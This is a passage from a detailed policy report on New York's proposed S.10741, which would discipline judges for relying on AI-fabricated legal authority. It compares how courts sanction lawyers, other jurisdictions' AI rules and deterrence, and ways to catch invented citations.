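The Commission could reasonably reply that it leaves legal errors alone to protect judges' freedom to interpret the law, and that a judge who cites a nonexistent case hasn't interpreted anything. Competent judges can disagree about what a decision means, but not about whether a court issued it. Punishing a judge for relying on a nonexistent decision doesn't pressure other judges to favor landlords or tenants. The argument is weaker when a judge misdescribes a real case, because the judge may honestly believe the description is right.

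Under the existing rules, the Commission could therefore discipline a judge who knowingly cited a fake case. It could probably also discipline one who did so recklessly, especially after a warning or more than once. A judge who carelessly missed one fake case would more likely receive a confidential letter or nothing. These are predictions, because it is unclear whether the Commission has ever disciplined a judge over invented authority.

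### How New York treats lawyers

Courts have much more experience dealing with lawyers who cite fabricated authority than with judges who do. When lawyers sign court papers in New York, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the papers are not frivolous. Under rules that long predate ChatGPT, a court can fine a lawyer whose papers fail that test. The professional conduct rules also forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court.

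An appeals court used the existing rules in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, the January 2026 appeal with 23 fake citations. According to NYSBA, the lawyer had cited many of the fake cases after learning about the problem. Paykin writes that the judges sanctioned the lawyer's client in addition to imposing the $5,000 fine, and that commentators called it the first such decision by a New York appeals court.

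Penalties vary widely. In October 2025, a New York trial court sanctioned a lawyer in *Ader v. Ader* over an error-filled AI brief. Ballard explains in *A Code of Artificial Conduct* that the lawyer had used AI again, without proper checking, to write the brief opposing sanctions. The judge also referred the lawyer to a disciplinary committee. In May 2026, an appeals court fined a litigant without a lawyer $250 for citing one nonexistent case. In August, Lebovits, a trial judge, declined to sanction a lawyer over a single quotation that AI had allegedly made up.

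The AI committee considered whether lawyers needed new rules as well. It rejected both banning AI and requiring lawyers to disclose its use, according to a passage from its report in Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026). The committee preferred a certification, "implicit in the act of signing the paper", that nothing in the paper is false or fictitious. Lawyers would not have to file an extra form.

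The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), which took effect on June 1, largely adopted this approach. The order created Part 161, a statewide policy against banning lawyers and litigants from using AI and against requiring them to disclose that use. A model rule attached to the order requires anyone who uses AI to check the paper for fabricated material, and their signature counts as a promise that they did.

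That model rule applies only in the courtrooms of judges who adopt it. The order leaves the checking requirement optional, though Paykin describes it as part of the statewide rule. The older certification that papers are not frivolous still applies everywhere. Judges can also write their own rules. Lebovits lists five judges in Brooklyn, Manhattan and Queens who require lawyers to say whether they used AI.

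Assembly bill A.8546 and its Senate companions, S.9794 and S.2698, would require anyone who drafts a court paper with generative AI to attach a separate affidavit disclosing the use of AI and certifying that a person has verified the content. Like S.10741, these bills are from the session that ends this month.

Paykin argues that A.8546 is unnecessary because courts can already punish the conduct that worries its sponsors. He cites *Mata* and *LeTennier*, in which judges sanctioned lawyers without any new law. He also objects that the bill's definition of AI is so broad that it could cover a spell-checker or the calendar on a lawyer's phone, and that the bill sets no penalty for leaving out the affidavit.

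Neither Paykin nor the committee was discussing S.10741. The committee published its report ten months before Hinchey introduced the bill, and Paykin's article appeared in July 2026. Two of Paykin's objections don't apply to the bill. It regulates false authority from any source, so it doesn't need a definition of AI, and it names the Commission as the enforcer.

His main objection, that existing rules are enough, also applies to judges, but it has better support for lawyers. New York courts have repeatedly sanctioned lawyers for fake citations, while there may be no precedent for disciplining a judge over them.

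Lawyers also face a stricter standard than the bill would set for judges. A court can sanction a lawyer who failed to make a reasonable inquiry, while a judge would have to be at least reckless. One justification is that a judge could lose office, while a lawyer may only have to pay a fine. Litigants may still find it odd that the bill would not punish a judge for carelessness that could get a lawyer sanctioned.

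### Would the bill be redundant?

The table compares the likely results under the AI policy, the conduct rules and the bill. It assumes that any false authority was material.

| What the judge did | AI policy | Part 100 | S.10741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly cited a fake case | Broken if AI produced the text | Misconduct | Misconduct |
| Signed a clerk's AI draft despite a specific warning about a fake case | Broken | Probably misconduct | Probably misconduct |
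| Signed a lawyer's proposed order despite the same warning | Checking rule doesn't apply | Probably misconduct | Probably misconduct |
| Carelessly missed one fake case | Possibly broken if chambers used AI | Possibly a private caution | Not misconduct |
| Put a sealed document into ChatGPT | Broken | Possibly misconduct | Not covered |
| Let a chatbot decide the case, using only real authority | Broken | Probably misconduct | Not covered |

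The argument that the bill is redundant relies on the first three rows. The conduct rules probably apply wherever S.10741 would, and they also cover problems that the bill does not. The court system can update its policy quickly, as it did when it dropped ChatGPT after seven months, while the Legislature may need a year or more to amend a statute. But the bill names no technology, so it would need fewer updates.

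A critic could even argue that the bill would weaken the existing rules. A judge charged with incompetence for carelessly using several fabricated authorities could point to the bill's exceptions and argue that the Legislature had chosen to punish only knowing or reckless use. A sentence in the bill preserving the existing rules would prevent this.

Supporters of the bill can reply that judges deserve clearer notice. Hinchey promises "a clear rule of judicial accountability" in a written justification quoted by the Post Journal. A judge who wants to know whether a fake citation is misconduct must now work it out from a broad duty of competence, two decisions about quite different conduct, and an appendix that its drafters describe as limited. Lebovits, writing before the bill existed, also thought the conduct rules left some uncertainty about AI and preferred clear statewide rules to case-by-case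 responses.

A definite rule would also help the Commission, which would not have to argue about whether a fake citation was merely a legal error, because the statute would already classify it as misconduct. That could make a first case faster and its result more predictable.

The bill is clearest about which type of error matters and less clear about how much checking a judge must do, such as whether to open every case or only the important ones. The AI committee's more practical, nonbinding advice is that judges should verify authorities in a reliable source and not ask another chatbot.

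The bill could give that advice more force. Its list of factors includes verification procedures and training, so the court system's policy and courses would be directly relevant to the penalty. The bill would also hold judges responsible for fake cases in proposed orders. The policy's checking rule does not cover those cases because it applies only to people who use AI themselves.

The court system could achieve much of this without the Legislature. With the Court of Appeals' approval, Zayas could add a sentence to Part 100 requiring judges to take reasonable steps to confirm that the authorities in their rulings exist. The rule would cover careless judges as well as reckless ones and avoid the question of whether legislators may define judicial misconduct. But judges would be writing the rule for themselves, and more than a year after announcing the AI policy, the court system does not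 appear to have proposed one.

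## Is New York the first to act against judges for this?

Hinchey may well be right that no other state has a statute making it misconduct for a judge to use fabricated legal authority. New York doesn't have one yet either, because S.10741 is still a bill. Several states regulated judges' use of AI before New York did, and all of them can already discipline judges under general conduct rules.

### What the bill would be first at

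Hinchey said the bill would be the first in the country to "hold judges accountable" for harmful reliance on AI. She seems to be right if she means the first statute that specifically defines this conduct as misconduct. One reason is that legislatures rarely write such rules. In most states, the highest court adopts the code of judicial conduct, so a similar rule in another state would probably appear in that code and might attract little attention.

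The claim that New York would be first is wrong if "accountable" just means that a judge can be punished. Every state has a body like New York's Commission, and most states base their codes on a model from the American Bar Association that requires judges to be competent and diligent. A judge in Ohio who knowingly cited a fake case would risk discipline today, although the judge could make the same arguments about legal error as a New York judge.

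### Other courts had AI policies first

The New York State Unified Court System made a similar claim in October 2025, when it announced its AI policy and called it "first-of-its-kind", a phrase the Queens Daily Eagle repeated a year later. The policy may be the first of its kind within New York, but two days after the announcement, PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025) listed California, Delaware, Illinois and Arizona as states that had adopted similar guidelines within the past year.

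Delaware's interim policy, which dates from October 2024, makes judges and court staff responsible for the accuracy of any work they do with AI and forbids them to let it make their decisions. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, which took effect in January 2025, allows judges to use AI but holds them responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. It applies the state's existing code of judicial conduct, so a judge who relied on an invented case would answer to the same code whether or not they had used AI.

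Other states have taken smaller steps. The newsletter *Oyez Oyez AI* reports that in the first half of 2025 South Carolina limited its courts to approved AI tools under supervision, Nevada wrote an AI guide for judges, and Arkansas proposed an order to keep internal court data out of AI systems. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted an interim AI policy that took effect in December 2025. *Can Judges Use AI?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast page on that policy, describes interim policies as temporary support rather than permanent rules.

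The newsletter also says that Michigan and West Virginia have "mandated" technological competence for judges. Both states did so in 2023 ethics opinions that interpreted judges' existing duties. These opinions are closer to Hinchey's purpose than most of the AI policies because they connect a judge's handling of AI to rules that carry discipline. But they deal with what a judge should know about the technology, and neither makes a false citation an offense.

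New York may be ahead on training. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), Michael Navin of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises court systems, said in June that the center knew of no state that specifically required AI training for judges. New York requires it, but only for judges who want to use the tools. A judge who avoids AI can skip the courses and still receive a clerk's draft or a proposed order that cites invented cases.

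### California

California addresses generative AI in a court rule, which is more binding than a policy. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court took effect on September 1, 2025, more than a month before New York announced its policy. Any California court that does not ban generative AI must adopt a policy that requires people to take reasonable steps to check AI material and correct anything hallucinated.

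The rule leaves a large gap for judges' rulings. The policies must cover everything court staff do with generative AI, but they must cover judges' use only for tasks other than deciding cases. A judge who used a chatbot to write a memo about courtroom schedules would fall under the local policy, but one who used it to draft a ruling might not.

A companion provision, Standard 10.80, covers judges' work on cases. It advises judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepare for them, and to correct hallucinations. That would seem to include a clerk's draft. But California's standards of judicial administration are recommendations, and this one sets no penalty.

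If a California judge signed a draft without checking it, the state's Commission on Judicial Performance could still use the standard as evidence that the judge had ignored published advice about a known danger. But it would have to bring the case under the general ethics code, much as New York's Commission would now.

California's legislature has also considered a bill, SB 574, that is easy to confuse with Hinchey's, but it mainly applies to lawyers. They would have to verify material that AI produced for them, including every citation. The version that the state Senate passed in January 2026 also covers arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties choose to settle a dispute outside court. Arbitrators could not delegate any part of their decision to generative AI and would have to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

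That version created no new misconduct rule for judges. Its rule for arbitrators also addresses a different problem from S.10741. An arbitrator who let a chatbot choose the winner would break that rule even if every citation were real. S.10741 would not forbid a judge from doing the same, though other rules probably do.

California's legislature had until August 31, 2026, to pass bills this session, and it is unclear whether SB 574 passed. Its passage would weaken Hinchey's claim only if legislators had amended it after January to cover judges' rulings.

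### Grassley's inquiry

The most public argument over this has been in the federal courts, where the two best-known cases happened. On October 6, 2025, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Judges Neals and Wingate about the errors in their withdrawn rulings. He told them judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Hinchey's bill would hold judges to a lower standard than lawyers by excusing carelessness that can get a New York lawyer sanctioned.

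Both judges replied within about two weeks, and Grassley published their letters on October 23. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he praised their honesty but asked the courts for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies".

Grassley was harsher in a speech on the Senate floor that month. In the text, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he describes the errors as "obviously reckless" and rejects the excuse that an intern or a clerk made them. He argues that a lawyer can't blame a paralegal for a bad brief, and that judges' names go on their orders.

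Grassley's reasoning is much stricter than S.10741. Under his reasoning, a signature is enough to make a judge responsible, while under the bill responsibility also depends on the judge's state of mind.

Grassley also worried that if the same thing had happened to a poor litigant or one without a lawyer, "the truth may never have come to light". That is a good argument for having judges check their own rulings rather than relying on complaints to expose errors.

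Grassley cited John Cronan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, as an example for other judges. Cronan had begun requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they had personally reviewed their filings. Grassley encouraged judges to hold themselves to the same standard, but the rule he described applies only to lawyers.

Grassley ended by warning that Congress would step in if the courts didn't fix the problem. The inquiry got two judges to explain themselves in public, which neither had fully done in court, but a Senate committee has no power to discipline judges.

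Congress does not appear to have followed through. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from March, would set up a task force on software that transcribes courtroom speech. It does not address invented cases in rulings.

### What federal judges have been told

The federal courts' guidance on AI predates Grassley's inquiry. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance in an October 21 letter to Grassley. The office had set up an AI task force earlier that year, and on July 31 it sent the task force's interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary, 11 days after the date on Wingate's first order.

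The guidance recommends that judges and staff independently verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating decisions to it. It advises "extreme caution" when AI helps with a new legal question, which is sensible because there may be no real case for the model to find. It also says judges are accountable for work done with AI and should consider whether to disclose its use.

The office calls these measures "suggestions" and says they are temporary. A judge who ignores them has not broken a rule, and the letter mentions no penalty. Individual courts can go further, but the rules then differ from court to court. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Law360 that each of the country's 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy.

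The permanent version had still not been issued more than a year later. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, reports remarks by Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the task force, after a meeting of senior federal judges in September 2026. The 24-member group had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance. Thomas expected more within a year, after which the proposals should go to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body.

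The courts have never published the 2025 guidance, so the public knows it mainly from the letter to Grassley. This makes it hard for a litigant to point out that a judge has ignored it. New York's policy is public, so a lawyer who suspects that a ruling contains AI errors can quote the policy.

At the same meeting, Thomas described uses of AI that involve little risk of false law. His own court, the Ninth Circuit, uses it to turn handwritten appeals into readable text, which helps because people without lawyers file 49% of its appeals. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits also use AI to check whether filings meet their formal requirements. The Fifth Circuit's use of AI in its clerk's office is consistent with its decision, around the same time, to take the Mississippi case away from Wingate.

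In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" a separate federal effort to write rules on AI, amid disagreement over the burdens on lawyers and how to define AI. The dispute appears to be about litigation, not how judges write rulings. S.10741 avoids the problem of defining AI.

### Who can discipline a federal judge

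S.10741 could not be used against federal judges, the kind of judge who inspired it. They hold office under the United States Constitution, and a state cannot punish federal officers for how they carry out their federal duties.

The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 governs complaints against federal judges. Anyone can file a complaint with the clerk of the regional appeals court, which for Wingate is the Fifth Circuit. Under the Fifth Circuit's copy of the national rules, the complaint should be signed and include a brief statement of the facts. The chief judge of the circuit reads it and can dismiss it, close it because the judge has already corrected the problem, or appoint a committee of judges to investigate.

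A complaint about an invented case could easily fail at this stage. The Act lets the chief judge dismiss a complaint that is directly related to the merits of a ruling, which protects judges from complaints by losing parties who simply disagree with them. The complainant would have to argue that the misconduct was signing an unchecked document or hiding the error afterwards, not getting the law wrong. Even then, a chief judge might decide that new safeguards like Wingate's and Neals's were a sufficient remedy.

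If the committee finds misconduct, the circuit's judicial council, which is also made up of judges, chooses the response. It can reprimand the judge privately or publicly, stop assigning the judge new cases for a time, or ask the judge to retire. Another committee of judges, the Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability, can review the result. In May 2026, for example, its *In re Judicial Complaint* reviewed a council's finding of misconduct that included an extramarital affair.

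A pause in new cases can be a heavy penalty. Judge Pauline Newman of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, has been suspended from new cases since 2023 after refusing to cooperate with an inquiry into her fitness. According to Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill*, lawyers think her case has exposed gaps in the Act that a newly introduced bill could fill.

Only Congress can remove a federal judge with life tenure, by impeachment in the House and conviction by two thirds of the Senate. The Senate has convicted eight judges in its history. New York's Commission and Court of Appeals can remove a state judge without the legislature, so a disciplinary case is a greater threat to a New York judge than to a federal judge, with or without Hinchey's bill.

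### Has any judge been disciplined?

No American judge appears to have been formally and publicly disciplined for including AI-generated law in a ruling. Removing Wingate from the Mississippi case protected the parties but was not a sanction.

A judge somewhere may have received a private warning over a fake citation. New York's letters of caution are confidential, and federal decisions often leave out names, as the May 2026 decision does by referring to "the subject judge". A private warning would do little to warn anyone else.

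Courts abroad have come closer to acting against judges for this. A junior civil judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, cited four nonexistent judgments from an AI tool in a property dispute. The state's High Court accepted that the judge had acted in good faith, and let the order stand because its legal principles were right. But in February 2026, India's Supreme Court stated that a decision based on fake judgments was misconduct and not just an error.

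The Indian court reached that view without a statute like Hinchey's, which supports the argument that New York doesn't need one. But the two Indian courts disagreed about how serious the same conduct was, and a clear rule is meant to prevent such disagreements. Under S.10741, the outcome would also have depended on whether the judge was reckless, so a judge who honestly trusted an unfamiliar tool might have avoided a penalty.

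Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's judges, opened an investigation in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited nonexistent precedents from ChatGPT. The judge blamed a member of staff. In Argentina, an appeals court in Chubut province annulled a criminal conviction in October 2025 because the trial judge had left a chatbot's reply in the text of the ruling. The court objected that the judge seemed to have delegated part of the decision to the chatbot, and it referred the matter for possible discipline. It is unclear whether either judge was punished.

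### The main rules compared

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Consequence for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S.10741 (proposed) | State judges | No knowing or reckless use of fabricated legal authority | Discipline, up to removal |
| New York | Court system's AI policy | Its judges and employees | Approved tools, training and checking of AI text | None of its own, but a breach could support a misconduct case |
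| Federal courts | Interim guidance, 2025 | Nobody (advice to judges and staff) | Verification of AI output and human decisions | None of its own |
| Federal courts | Judicial Conduct and Disability Act | Federal judges below the Supreme Court | Conduct that does not harm the courts' work | Reprimand or a pause in new cases; removal of life-tenured judges only by Congress |
| California | Rule 10.430 | Courts, their staff, and judges when not deciding cases | A ban on generative AI or a policy that includes checking | None of its own |
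| California | Standard 10.80 | Nobody (advice to judges deciding cases) | Reasonable steps to verify AI material | None of its own |
| California | SB 574 (January 2026 version) | Lawyers and arbitrators | Verified citations; no delegation of arbitrators' decisions to AI | None |
| Delaware | Interim policy, 2024 | Judges and court staff | Accurate work and human decisions | Possible discipline under general conduct rules |
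| Illinois | Supreme Court policy, 2025 | Judges, court staff and lawyers | Responsibility for the final work, with or without AI | Possible discipline under general conduct rules |

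## Would the threat of discipline keep invented law out of rulings?

The threat would probably make some judges check their rulings more carefully, but it is hard to say how many. The closest evidence comes from lawyers, who still file fake citations even though courts have punished them for it since 2023. That doesn't prove that punishment has no effect. Keeping invented law out of rulings also depends heavily on whether somebody in chambers reads the cited cases before the judge signs.

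### The argument for deterrence

Checking a citation takes a few minutes, and a judge with a crowded calendar saves time by skipping it. If skipping it could lead to public censure, the judge has a reason to check or to make sure a clerk does.

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a law review article about lawyers' fake citations, says that whether a punishment deters people depends on how certain, severe and quick it is. S.10741 looks strongest on severity. A censure costs a judge no money, but it is public and permanent, and judges care about their reputations. Speed is a weakness, since the town justice Donald Hull was censured more than two years after the hearing that led to his censure.

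The biggest problem is that discipline is far from certain. Suppose that one unchecked draft in ten contains a fake case, that somebody notices one fake in ten, and that one in ten of the noticed fakes leads to discipline. A judge would then face discipline for one unchecked draft in a thousand. If checking a draft takes half an hour, the judge would have to spend 500 hours checking to avoid one penalty. These numbers are made up, but even if discipline were ten times as likely, the judge would have to spend 50 hours. A judge who cared only about discipline might well skip the checking.

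The bill has a better chance of changing how judges run their offices. Even if the threat of discipline is too remote to influence every ruling, it might be enough to get judges to set up routine checks. They have to do that only once, and the checks would count in their favor if a fake case slipped through.

### What happened with lawyers

Rodriguez lists 50 federal decisions on whether to sanction lawyers for AI hallucinations under Rule 11, which makes lawyers vouch for the papers they sign. Only seven predate 2025, although *Mata v. Avianca* had widely publicized the danger in June 2023. Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and some judges agree. In May 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent" in a case where a lawyer had filed fake citations three times.

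One possible reason is that the penalties are small. The fines on individual lawyers in these cases ranged from $250 to $7,500. Some courts have imposed much heavier penalties. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500 and permanently dismissed the clients' claims. A Florida lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 towards the other side's legal costs, and Paykin mentions a Colorado lawyer who was suspended for a year and a day.

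Punishment is also unpredictable, even within one court. In August 2026 a judge in Delaware's federal court, Choe-Groves (2026), let a lawyer off with a warning because the lawyer understood how serious his error was. Three months later a magistrate judge in the same court imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over a brief with invented authorities but spared a third, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

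Still, the growing number of cases doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because many more lawyers now use AI. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms in the United States used generative AI at work. For example, if the number of lawyers using AI grew fivefold and the number filing fake citations tripled, the share of AI users who file them would fall by 40%.

Courts and lawyers have probably also become better at finding fakes. A New York appeals court has said that it expects lawyers to report fake citations in their opponents' briefs, according to Marshall Dennehey. Courts and lawyers would find more fakes by searching more, even if lawyers filed no more of them, but it is unclear how much of the increase this explains.

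Most of the American entries in Damien Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers. Many of these people have probably never heard of *Mata*, and New York judges are not imposing big fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers' AI Mistakes* (2026). Their filings are weak evidence of whether sanctions deter lawyers. But the lack of a lawyer can't explain the 50 decisions that Rodriguez lists, which all involve lawyers.

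This year's fall in new database entries doesn't prove that sanctions work either, since better AI models could explain it. A fair test would compare courts that punished fake citations heavily with similar courts that didn't, over the same period, but nobody appears to have done one.

Judges might respond more strongly than lawyers to the threat of discipline. They are a much smaller group, and the Commission publishes its disciplinary decisions, so most New York judges would soon hear about the first censure for citing a fake case. This is a guess, because there is no record of such a censure.

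### *Leiske v. Kidd*

A Delaware case shows that false law can get past someone who knows the risk well. In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The brief contained fabricated quotations and false descriptions of cases.

According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used the tool to help draft and shorten his arguments, and left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

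Five days after Rollo filed the brief, the other side pointed out the errors. He admitted the next day that he had used AI, and he filed a corrected version. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Judge Will (2026) found that Rollo had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. The corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial interests of people who run companies. That decision is about the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

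Rollo also complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

In November the court fined Rollo $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The fine came almost ten months after he filed the brief, and his clients had already won the disputed point in February.

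The chair of an AI subcommittee must have known that AI tools invent law and that courts punish lawyers for filing it. Neither that knowledge nor the two people assigned to check kept invented law out of the filing. One case can't show how often deterrence fails, because lawyers who checked their briefs out of fear of a fine don't appear in court records. But a judge could easily make the same mistake by signing a draft that two clerks had supposedly checked.

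### The likely objections

No judge, bar group or legal scholar appears to have published a response to S.10741 yet. Critics seem most likely to object that judges would hide their errors, that judges would be blamed for their clerks' mistakes, and that people would use complaints to attack unpopular rulings. These objections and the replies to them are inferences from the bill and similar disputes.

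The worry about hiding errors is realistic. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a paper with fabricated quotations, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor. In California, a lawyer who tried to hide his use of AI was fined $2,500 and must now file a declaration in every case he handles, according to Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026). Hiding the truth made things worse for both men, but these reports don't include people who hide it successfully.

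The bill counts prompt correction in a judge's favor, but only as one factor, so a judge who finds a fake case in an old ruling can't be sure that admitting it is safe. If nobody else has noticed, the judge's admission could start the investigation.

Lawyers in federal court have a clearer incentive than judges to correct their errors. When an opponent threatens to seek sanctions under Rule 11, a lawyer who withdraws the faulty paper within 21 days is safe from that motion. Rodriguez would abolish this protection for AI hallucinations, because a lawyer who escapes without a penalty has little reason to change. Leniency towards judges would also encourage them to admit errors but weaken the threat that is supposed to make them check their work.

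Leniency seems better for a judge's first error, because the people harmed may never discover the error themselves. The Commission could announce that a judge who corrects such an error openly, before anyone complains, will normally receive only a confidential letter. Openness matters because, under the bill as the Post Journal describes it, a judge who quickly replaced a faulty order without explanation, as Judge Henry Wingate did in Mississippi, could still get credit for acting promptly.

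The objection about clerks is weaker, because the bill punishes only judges who act knowingly or recklessly. Will was stricter with Rollo, writing that lawyers cannot rely on a paralegal to meet their duty to check. But courts sometimes make allowances. The lawyer whom the Delaware magistrate judge spared had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. A judge who gets a clerk's draft an hour before a deadline is in a similar position.

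The bill might be harder on clerks than on judges. A judge under investigation has a strong reason to blame the clerk who wrote the draft, and a clerk who expects this may hide any use of AI. The judge would then be less able to tell which drafts need the most checking. Judges could reduce this risk by promising not to punish clerks who admit using AI.

People could also use the new rule to attack judges whose decisions they dislike. In March 2026, Republican members of the Legislature's judiciary committees filed a complaint against Chief Judge Rowan Wilson, who had called the state's sentencing laws "stupid", and publicized it in the New York State Senate's *Assembly and Senate Republican Judiciary Committee Members File Misconduct Complaint* (2026). The complaint was about his public remarks, not a ruling, but it shows that critics can publicize a complaint months before the Commission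 rejects it.

The New York County Lawyers Association called earlier Senate proposals an attempt to exert "increased and unwarranted control over the judicial branch". It could raise a similar objection to S.10741, although this bill leaves each case to the Commission and the Court of Appeals.

The best reply is that staff can quickly check whether a case exists and, if it does, dismiss a complaint that calls it invented, however unpopular the ruling. Complaints that a judge misdescribed a real case will take longer to assess. Losing parties may also ask chatbots to find errors in rulings. GPT-5 raised many false alarms in the test on legal briefs, so the Commission could receive many complaints about errors that don't exist.

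### Which checks would catch what

Discipline comes after a ruling that relies on invented law has done harm. The measures in the table could prevent some of these errors or limit the harm.

| Measure | Invented case | Made-up quotation | Real case misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed copy of every cited case | Catches it | Misses it unless someone reads the copy | Misses it unless someone reads the copy |
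| Second reviewer who reads the cases | Catches it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| Citation-checking software | Usually catches it | Catches some | Often misses it |
| Ban on AI drafting in chambers | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some |
| Public correction | Limits the damage once someone notices | Limits the damage once someone notices | Limits the damage once someone notices |

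Printing every cited case, as Wingate's staff must now do, is an easy way to prove that the cases exist. It also puts the decisions in front of the judge, who may then read them. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, Judge Michael Wilner found a brief's arguments at least intriguing and looked up the decisions to learn more, only to find that they didn't exist. Rodriguez reports that Wilner described a "scarier outcome" in which he would have put the fake authorities in an order.

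Somebody still has to read the cited cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did this with a motion filed by the company IBSpot.com and found eight places where the lawyers had misdescribed or misquoted authorities or relied on courts whose decisions didn't apply. The opposing side had flagged only one false quotation, so the court would have missed most of the errors if it had relied on the opponent.

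A second reviewer has to do more than initial the draft. In *Leiske*, two people were supposed to check the citations. A judge could ask the reviewer to mark the passage in each case that supports the ruling, which is hard to do without reading the case. If there isn't time to check every citation this way, the reviewer should start with the cases that decide a disputed point. In the earlier example of the tenant who lost her $4,000 deposit, that would mean checking one case.

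Software is quicker but less thorough. A program that only looks up case names would have accepted *Perconti* because the case is real. A program that compares quotations with the originals would have had less to check after Rollo removed the quotation marks. AI tools that read the decisions can do better, but even GPT-5 missed some misstated holdings.

A ban on AI in chambers did not stop Judge Julien Neals's intern from using it, and such a ban cannot keep a fake case out of a lawyer's proposed order. A ban that covered only drafting would also not prevent errors that begin in research. A wider ban would rule out using AI to collect cases on a legal issue, which Lebovits recommends and which could help a judge find real authority that both sides had missed.

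A public correction can stop other people from relying on a false ruling, even though it cannot prevent the ruling from being issued. For that to work, the correction should list each false citation or quotation. A lawyer who had copied a made-up quotation from Neals's first opinion could not have learned from the vague footnote in the final version that the quotation was false.
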